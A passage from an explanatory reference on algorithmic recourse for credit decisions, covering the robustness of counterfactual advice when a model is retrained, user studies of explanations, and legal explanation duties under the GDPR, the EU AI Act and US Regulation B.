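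The proof that ICR remains valid after the model is retrained needs one of two further assumptions. Either the unobserved influences on a person change between applications, or they stay the same and combine with the observed features in certain simple ways, such as by addition.

The tests covered five kinds of artificial data and one model of college grades, retrained on data in which a third of the people had followed the advice. On the college data, the acceptance rate for those people fell by nearly 80% with ordinary counterfactuals and with causal recourse. With ICR, acceptance rates didn't change in any test. These were hard tests for the other two methods, because König and colleagues deliberately made effects easier to change than causes. The results are good evidence that advice can stop working because people follow it, but not of how often this would happen in practice.

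ICR also requires more knowledge than any other method in this section, because the lender has to know what causes people to repay as well as how their features affect one another. Becoming able to repay may take far more effort than changing the model's decision, and some people may have no practical way to do it.

### When everyone gets the same advice

A recourse summary affects these risks in different ways depending on its form. Suppose the lender raises its threshold from 50 to 55 after Ana, Ben and Cara have acted on one of the three income summaries from earlier sections:

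| Summary | Scores of Ana, Ben and Cara | Still approved at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone earns £22,000 more | 62, 50, 71 | Ana and Cara |
| Ben earns £22,000 more, the others £10,000 | 50, 50, 59 | Cara |
| One direction, with each person's smallest sufficient increase | 50, 50, 50 | Nobody |

Crude advice happens to give most people a safety margin, which closely fitted advice removes. Ben never has a margin, because any fixed amount that covers him is set to match his own shortfall.

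Competition is a worse problem for fixed actions. In a linear model, the same increase adds the same number of points to everyone's score, so it can't change the order of the refused applicants. If there is one loan and all three earn £22,000 more, Cara gets it, as she would have if nobody had earned more. Jabbari's common target is different because it gives everyone the same score to reach rather than the same change to make.

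Shared advice can also speed up the process that König and colleagues describe, since many people change the same few features at once. In GLOBE-CE's chart for the German credit data, a change of account status alone was enough to get 81% of refused applicants approved. If that change doesn't make people better able to repay, a model retrained after most of them made it would give account status less weight.

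The tests of AReS, GLOBE-CE, GLANCE and SOGAR described in earlier sections all scored the advice on the model it was designed for and set no limit on how many people could be approved. Such tests are enough for auditing the current model, but not for checking advice that a lender plans to publish. The lender could apply a summary's actions to its past applicants, retrain the model and count how many the new model still approves. To retrain it, the lender would have to assume how many of those applicants had become able to repay, which it can't learn from its existing records.

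## Experiments with people, 2021 to 2026

Almost all the results so far come from running methods on stored records. They show what would happen if people understood the advice and followed it. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) found that 36 of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations reported a study with participants, and 25 of the 117 (21%) tested a particular method this way. Researchers had compared only 7 of the 100 methods with a rival method in a test with people. Keane and colleagues also thought many of the studies had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics.

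Nobody seems to have updated this count, and Choudhury and colleagues still relied on it in July 2025. By then there were more than 350 methods, according to *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). Studies with people have become more common since 2021, but Keane and colleagues had found that the share of such studies was falling because new methods appeared even faster.

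### Predicting who is over the limit

A common test of an explanation is whether people who have read it can predict the model's other decisions. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, ran this test with 127 people and a simulated app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. Participants saw each drinker's sex and weight, the units of alcohol drunk, the time spent drinking and whether the drinker had a full stomach, then guessed the app's answer.

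For the first 40 cases, participants saw the right answer after each guess. One group also read a counterfactual, for instance that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a cause, for instance that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback. The satisfaction and trust scores are each the sum of eight ratings from 1 to 5.

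| What participants read | Correct answers, all cases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group got about two more cases in 40 right than the control group, a difference too large to put down to chance. The group that read causes did not differ reliably from either. Half of the drinkers were over the limit, so giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%, and participants learned little by that standard.

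People rated counterfactual explanations well above causal ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The comparison slightly favored counterfactuals, because they also give a value that would have changed the answer. Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a simulated insulin app. People who read contrastive rules said they understood the app better, but they predicted its decisions no better and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

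Whichever explanation they read, participants got better with practice at cases that depended on sex or a full stomach, but not at those that depended on weight, units or time. Most loan advice concerns amounts of money, so it may be among the harder kinds to learn from.

### Feeding aliens

In the game Alien Zoo, players choose how many leaves from each of five plants to feed a pack of aliens, which grows or shrinks depending on the meal. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, found that players who received counterfactual feedback did better than those who received none, and considered the game's feedback more usable.

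The same researchers then used the game to test whether plausible counterfactuals help more than close ones. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), they recruited 100 people online and analysed the 74 who passed checks for attention and effort. After every second round, one group saw the smallest change to its last meals that would have given a better result. The other group saw only meals that occurred in the model's training data. Under the hidden rule, plant 2 made the pack grow only alongside one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

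The group with the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected the plausible feedback to work better. The difference was reliable only in the last 2 of the 12 rounds. Each round multiplies the existing pack, so good choices take time to show. The groups rated the feedback almost equally helpful, at 3.7 and 3.6 out of 5. The more successful group was no better at saying which plants mattered.

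The result is evidence against the assumption that a realistic counterfactual is automatically more useful. But players did not know what aliens normally eat, so a realistic meal could not have seemed more sensible to them than any other. Loan applicants know roughly what people like them earn and save, so they might respond differently.

### One target for five people

The experiment closest to testing a recourse summary began with dairy farmers who were trying out software that predicted illness in individual cows. They often saw the same prediction for several similar cows, and thought they would learn more about the herd from one explanation for the whole group than from a different one for each cow.

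A group counterfactual gives everyone in a group the same target, such as the £50,000 income set earlier for Ana, Ben and Cara. In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023) tested these explanations on 207 people, using a model that predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Warren, Delaney and colleagues (2024) also reported user tests of group counterfactuals in *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually*.

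The 2023 experiment had the same two phases as the drink-driving one. The first 40 cases consisted of eight sets of five similar people. Some participants saw a separate target for each person, some saw one target for all five, and some saw the shared target with a note that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

| Explanations | Correct answers, last 40 cases | Satisfaction | Trust |
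|---|---|---|---|
| Separate targets | 81.6% | 26.6 | 24.3 |
| Shared target | 83.9% | 25.8 | 24.8 |
| Shared target and note | 83.2% | 28.5 | 25.9 |

The main statistical tests found no reliable difference between the groups on any measure. Warren and colleagues nevertheless report "modest but definite improvements" in understanding, because further tests found a rising trend from the first row to the third. The averages don't support this very well, since accuracy is highest and satisfaction lowest in the middle row. The trend tests also compared the groups question by question, so they don't show that new participants would produce the same order.

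The experiment had little chance of finding a large effect. Participants got about 80% of cases right from the start, which left little room to improve. The cases also came in random order, so people with the same target were usually scattered among others. Accuracy tended to be higher for sets whose members happened to appear close together. However, there were only eight sets, and the pattern also appeared to some extent with separate targets.

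No participant in this experiment saw a recourse summary, which covers the whole group at once. The AReS and GLOBE-CE studies did show people summaries, but they analysed only 20 and 16 responses, and the questions were about bias. Nobody has shown that a summary helps people predict a model's decisions better than a good set of individual explanations does.

### Advice that ignores the timetable

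Barocas and colleagues had warned that a lender's advice can be wrong for someone because of facts the lender doesn't have. Upadhyay and colleagues tested this in 2025 with three experiments about internships. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been rejected. They read the refusal letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible.

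The letter gave either a counterfactual or reason codes, a list of the features that had counted most in the decision. The program that produced the explanations had no information about when the college offered each course. The timetable suited the recommended courses for some participants but made the courses slow to complete for others.

In the first experiment, both kinds of letter led to about the same rate of acceptance, but when the timetable was unhelpful, students whose counsellors had read a counterfactual got in later. Most of these counsellors said they had focused on getting the student accepted, while those with reason codes more often considered speed as well. In the second experiment, adding the relative importance of each feature to the list made no difference. In the third, giving two counterfactuals instead of one raised the acceptance rate, but with an unhelpful timetable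 students still got in later than with reason codes.

Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments. If the researchers had asked only which explanation people preferred, they would have recommended explanations that could waste students' time.

This finding is compatible with the criticism of feature lists at the start of this reference, though the two seem to conflict. A list lets people plan around circumstances only they know about, provided changing the listed features can win approval.

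### What people accept as a small change

Methods that minimise distance assume that people are more willing to make smaller changes. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this assumption on 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan. Participants entered their own details for an imaginary loan worth a third of their income. A hidden rule rejected any loan above a quarter of income, so everyone was refused and then received five pieces of advice.

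To write the advice, the researchers searched a pool of 4,057 profiles for people who earned a third more than the participant, and chose five. One had the fewest differences from the participant, one had the smallest total difference, and the researchers drew the other three at random. The advice consisted of the differences between the participant and the person in the chosen profile, such as a higher position, longer service or a better English test score.

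Distance was unrelated to whether participants accepted the advice. Their willingness to act on it was highest at the smallest distance and about the same at all others. If this is true more generally, reducing the average change in a summary from 20 steps to 10 may not persuade anyone to act, although offering a very small change might. But some of the listed facts, such as whether a person used LinkedIn, must have seemed odd conditions for a car loan, and this could have hidden an effect of distance.

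Other studies suggest that distance doesn't capture everything people value in a counterfactual. Users of *GAM Coach* (2023), an interactive tool for planning recourse, preferred small changes to large ones, but they also chose plans because they could control the changes or because the changes would be good for them anyway. Some skipped plans that made no sense to them. Keane and colleagues also describe a series of studies in which people rated explanations with two or three changed features much higher than those with one.

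People also disagree about what is easy, as Choudhury and colleagues found when they fitted costs to each participant's choices. In an earlier, less informative test, reported in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators acted as 100 invented people. They chose the advice from that paper's method 57% of the time, against 25% for the method of Ustun and colleagues. The annotators had been given each person's preferences as scores, so the result shows that the advice matched those scores, not that real people would find it easier.

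One remedy is to ask applicants what they want. *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (2023) reports a one-question survey of 40 students and employees, in which 60% wanted to score each feature by preference and 30% wanted several options to choose from. But people may not enjoy the scoring in practice. Budde and colleagues, whose own applicants were simulated, cite a 2024 study by Koh and colleagues in which participants benefited more from ruling out changes or setting limits on them, and ranking features by priority took more mental effort.

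Budde and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Uth and colleagues in which people were more satisfied when they could state their preferences, but didn't consistently react better to advice that followed those preferences. Satisfaction can therefore rise without better advice, so a satisfaction survey can't show whether a method has made recourse easier. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) offers a more specific questionnaire about whether people could act on an explanation. Its scores agreed with the choices of other participants who compared the same explanations in pairs, but both the scores and the choices are still opinions about acting.

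### Whether anyone gets the loan

No published study seems to have given counterfactual advice to real refused applicants and followed them until they reapplied. Participants in these experiments risked only a few minutes of their time or a small bonus. The experiments can show that people misunderstand an explanation or choose badly after reading it, but not whether Ana would find a way to earn another £10,000 or would still be trying a year later.

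Some experiments let people apply more than once. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), 368 people applied repeatedly for simulated loans and could try to improve their qualifications, though improving a simulated credit score takes far less effort than improving a real one. Those who started with higher credit scores made fewer attempts to improve but kept interacting with the model for more rounds. On average, people were equally willing to continue whether or not the model was fair.

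American lenders already have to tell refused applicants the reasons for the refusal, so a lender could run a field trial by varying the letter. It could randomly assign applicants to receive the usual list of reasons, a counterfactual or the fixed terms from a recourse summary, then record who reapplied, who got a loan and who repaid it. Random assignment matters because some people would get a raise or clear their debts whichever letter they received. The lender would also have to count loans and repayments separately to distinguish improvement from gaming.

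## What the law requires of explanations, 2018 to 2026

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues claimed that counterfactual explanations could "meet and exceed" the requirements of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. This claim was easy to defend because they read the GDPR as requiring very little. The EU's highest court has since read the law as requiring more, and in 2025 it described something close to a counterfactual as one possible way to comply.

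### A right that appears only in the preamble

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

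Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation that makes such decisions to tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require this around the time the organisation obtains the data, while Article 15 lets people ask for it at any time. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves.

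Wachter and colleagues concluded that no binding right to an explanation existed. The European Parliament had proposed putting one in the article itself, but the final text left it out. They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision has been made, so the information can only be a general overview. Article 15 uses the same words, so they argued that it must mean the same thing. A working party of national data protection regulators took a similar view of Article 15. If this reading was right, a lender could comply by stating in its privacy notice what kinds of data it used and why they were relevant, and any counterfactual about Ana's own refusal would give her more than the law required.

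Other lawyers pointed out that people can use Article 15 after a decision. The commentator von Lewinski argued that the article therefore entitles them to the main reasons for that decision, which would in effect be a right to an explanation.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

The first major ruling dealt with who has to explain a decision. A German woman, called OQ in the court papers, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose which factors it had used or their weights, saying these were trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

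In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore prohibits such scoring unless one of its exceptions applies.

The Court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then have no duty to explain its score, and the lender generally couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. The ruling puts the duty on the agency, which has that information. An agency can work out how OQ's score would change with different data, but to tell her what would have got her the loan, it would also need to know what score the bank required.

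### The ten-euro phone contract

The second ruling dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that the agency hadn't explained itself properly, and another court had to decide what a proper explanation would be. That court's expert recommended disclosing CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let CK check this, the expert also recommended disclosing a list of scores produced by the same rule over the surrounding year.

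In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the organisation from this duty.

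In the single sentence that comes closest to counterfactuals, the Court wrote that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This allows a national court to accept such an explanation but doesn't oblige anyone to provide one. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), uses equally cautious wording, describing this kind of information as something that "could in particular be appropriate".

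The sentence also doesn't require the change to be the smallest possible or one the person could make. A single counterfactual might not satisfy the rest of the judgment. If the lender tells Ana only that an income of £50,000 would have been enough, she won't know that it also used her savings and debt. A safer letter would say that £10,000 more income or £5,000 more savings would have changed the result, but that clearing her debt would not. This covers all three kinds of data and is still short.

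The Court held that an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret. Counterfactuals don't entirely remove the risk of revealing a trade secret, since three letters were enough to work out the example lender's whole formula.

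The 2017 claim has therefore held up better than the legal argument behind it. The Court rejected the view that Article 15 requires only a general overview, but it accepted that information about how different data would have changed the result might be enough. It is now plausible that counterfactual explanations meet the legal requirement in some cases, though the claim that they exceed it is much harder to defend.

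These rulings don't bind courts in Britain, which has left the EU and amended its own version of Article 22 in 2025.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act includes a right to an explanation in a binding article, Article 86. It covers people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect fraud.

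The person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't mention how different data would have changed the result. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it isn't limited to decisions made solely by a machine, so it can cover a loan officer who refuses Ana after looking at her score. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will probably be used mainly in cases like Ana's.

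It is less clear when people can start using it. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. This amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027.

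The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes the postponed part as sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. A refused applicant cannot safely rely on Article 86 before December 2027, because it gives rights only against high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. Article 86 itself is in a later chapter, so it has arguably applied since August 2026.

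### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American duty is narrower, but it applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons, and those reasons must be specific. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score. A typical reason is that the applicant's card balances are too high compared with their credit limits.

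Such a reason leaves open what change would have been enough. A counterfactual answers that question, but it may not identify the main problem.

Under the CFPB's official interpretation, lenders can find the principal reasons by comparing an applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Cara scored 49. Suppose the people she is compared with have an average income of £41,000, savings of £6,000 and debt of £2,000, which gives a score of 51.

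| Feature | Cara | Average of those who just passed | Effect on Cara's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £45,000 | £41,000 | +4 |
| Savings | £2,000 | £6,000 | −8 |
| Debt | £0 | £2,000 | +2 |

The principal reason for the applicant's denial is her low savings, the only feature that counts against her. The smallest change that would get her approved, with each change divided by the feature's spread, is another £1,000 of income. A letter containing only that counterfactual would be true, but it would cite her income, on which she already does better than people who were approved. An American lender could add a counterfactual to its list of reasons but couldn't safely use one in place of the list.

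In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders using complex algorithms must give specific and accurate reasons even if they don't understand their own models. In a second circular in September 2023, it added that lenders can't tick the nearest item on the regulator's sample form if it isn't the real reason. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of how they spend money would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

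The CFPB withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on either circular should check its current status. Regulation B itself requires specific and principal reasons and makes no exception for complex models, so that duty applies whether or not the circulars are still in effect.

### Contesting an old decision or getting a new one

Recourse concerns a future decision, while contesting concerns one the lender has already made. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information on which to base a demand that an organisation revoke a decision. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

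Someone seeking recourse assumes that the lender's advice is honest and that both sides want it to work, while someone contesting a decision suspects a mistake that the lender may prefer not to reveal. Since a refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, the lender can choose one that doesn't reveal any mistake.

The same counterfactual rarely helps someone both to get a better decision and to challenge the one they received. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with another year's experience and would also have been hired if he were white. He can act on the first counterfactual by gaining experience, while the second gives him grounds for complaint, even if it counts as a larger change under a distance measure. Advice limited to things people can change would never mention his race, which is the problem Barocas and colleagues raised. In the Austrian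 phone case, the expert's examples of the data behind CK's score were her date of birth, address and sex. If she had learned that a man with the same record would have passed, it would not have helped her get the contract, but she would have had a strong reason to challenge the refusal.

Ruling out discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman who isn't white and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Checking every combination of n such features, with one alternative value for each, takes 2ⁿ − 1 counterfactuals, or 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

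A model can be generally accurate but wrong about one person. Huang and Grote describe a vegan man whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, your risk would not be high" reflects a real pattern, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him challenge the prediction, but only because he knows enough medicine to see what is wrong with it.

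If the problem is a wrong entry in the record, the lender can show people their data, ask them to confirm it and run the model again, which is easier than providing any counterfactual. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court likewise treated checking the data as a right independent of any explanation of the logic.

Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals, which would give those people some control over what they learn. They accept that the number of tests would have to be limited to protect the model and other people's privacy, and that many people wouldn't know what to test. They therefore suggest providing case workers who know the law and the model, which would make counterfactuals much more expensive than they first appear.

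Winning a review may not settle the matter, since the GDPR doesn't specify how the organisation must make the new decision. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that if a human makes it, with or without the model's advice, the person can't contest it again under Article 22 because it is no longer based solely on automated processing. The person can still contest it if the organisation corrects the data and lets the model decide again.

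According to the Court, the main purpose of the information under Article 15 is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, but most of the methods in this reference look for changes that would win approval in future. A lender could therefore use one of them to write a letter that a court accepts as intelligible but that does little to help the applicant find out whether the refusal was wrong.

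### No duty to summarise recourse for everyone

None of these provisions requires a recourse summary. Article 15, Article 86 and Regulation B all entitle individuals to information about their own cases. An organization can meet Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR with a general notice to everyone, but the notice describes how the system works rather than what people who were refused would have to change.

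A recourse summary serves what Huang and Grote call justification, which means showing that using a model at all is defensible. They argue that developers and the organisations that use the model should bear this burden, since ordinary applicants can't be expected to audit it. Some European rules concern whole populations. Recital 71 of the GDPR, for instance, calls for statistical methods and safeguards that prevent discriminatory effects. But a lender could test its model for discrimination by comparing groups' refusal rates, without calculating how hard it is for each group to get approved.

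The law does make such calculations easier in some ways. An audit of recourse by ethnic group needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR normally restricts. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow more organisations to process such data to detect and correct bias, including organisations that use high-risk systems they did not develop. They may do so only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. National data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work, so they could obtain the material to produce a recourse summary themselves.
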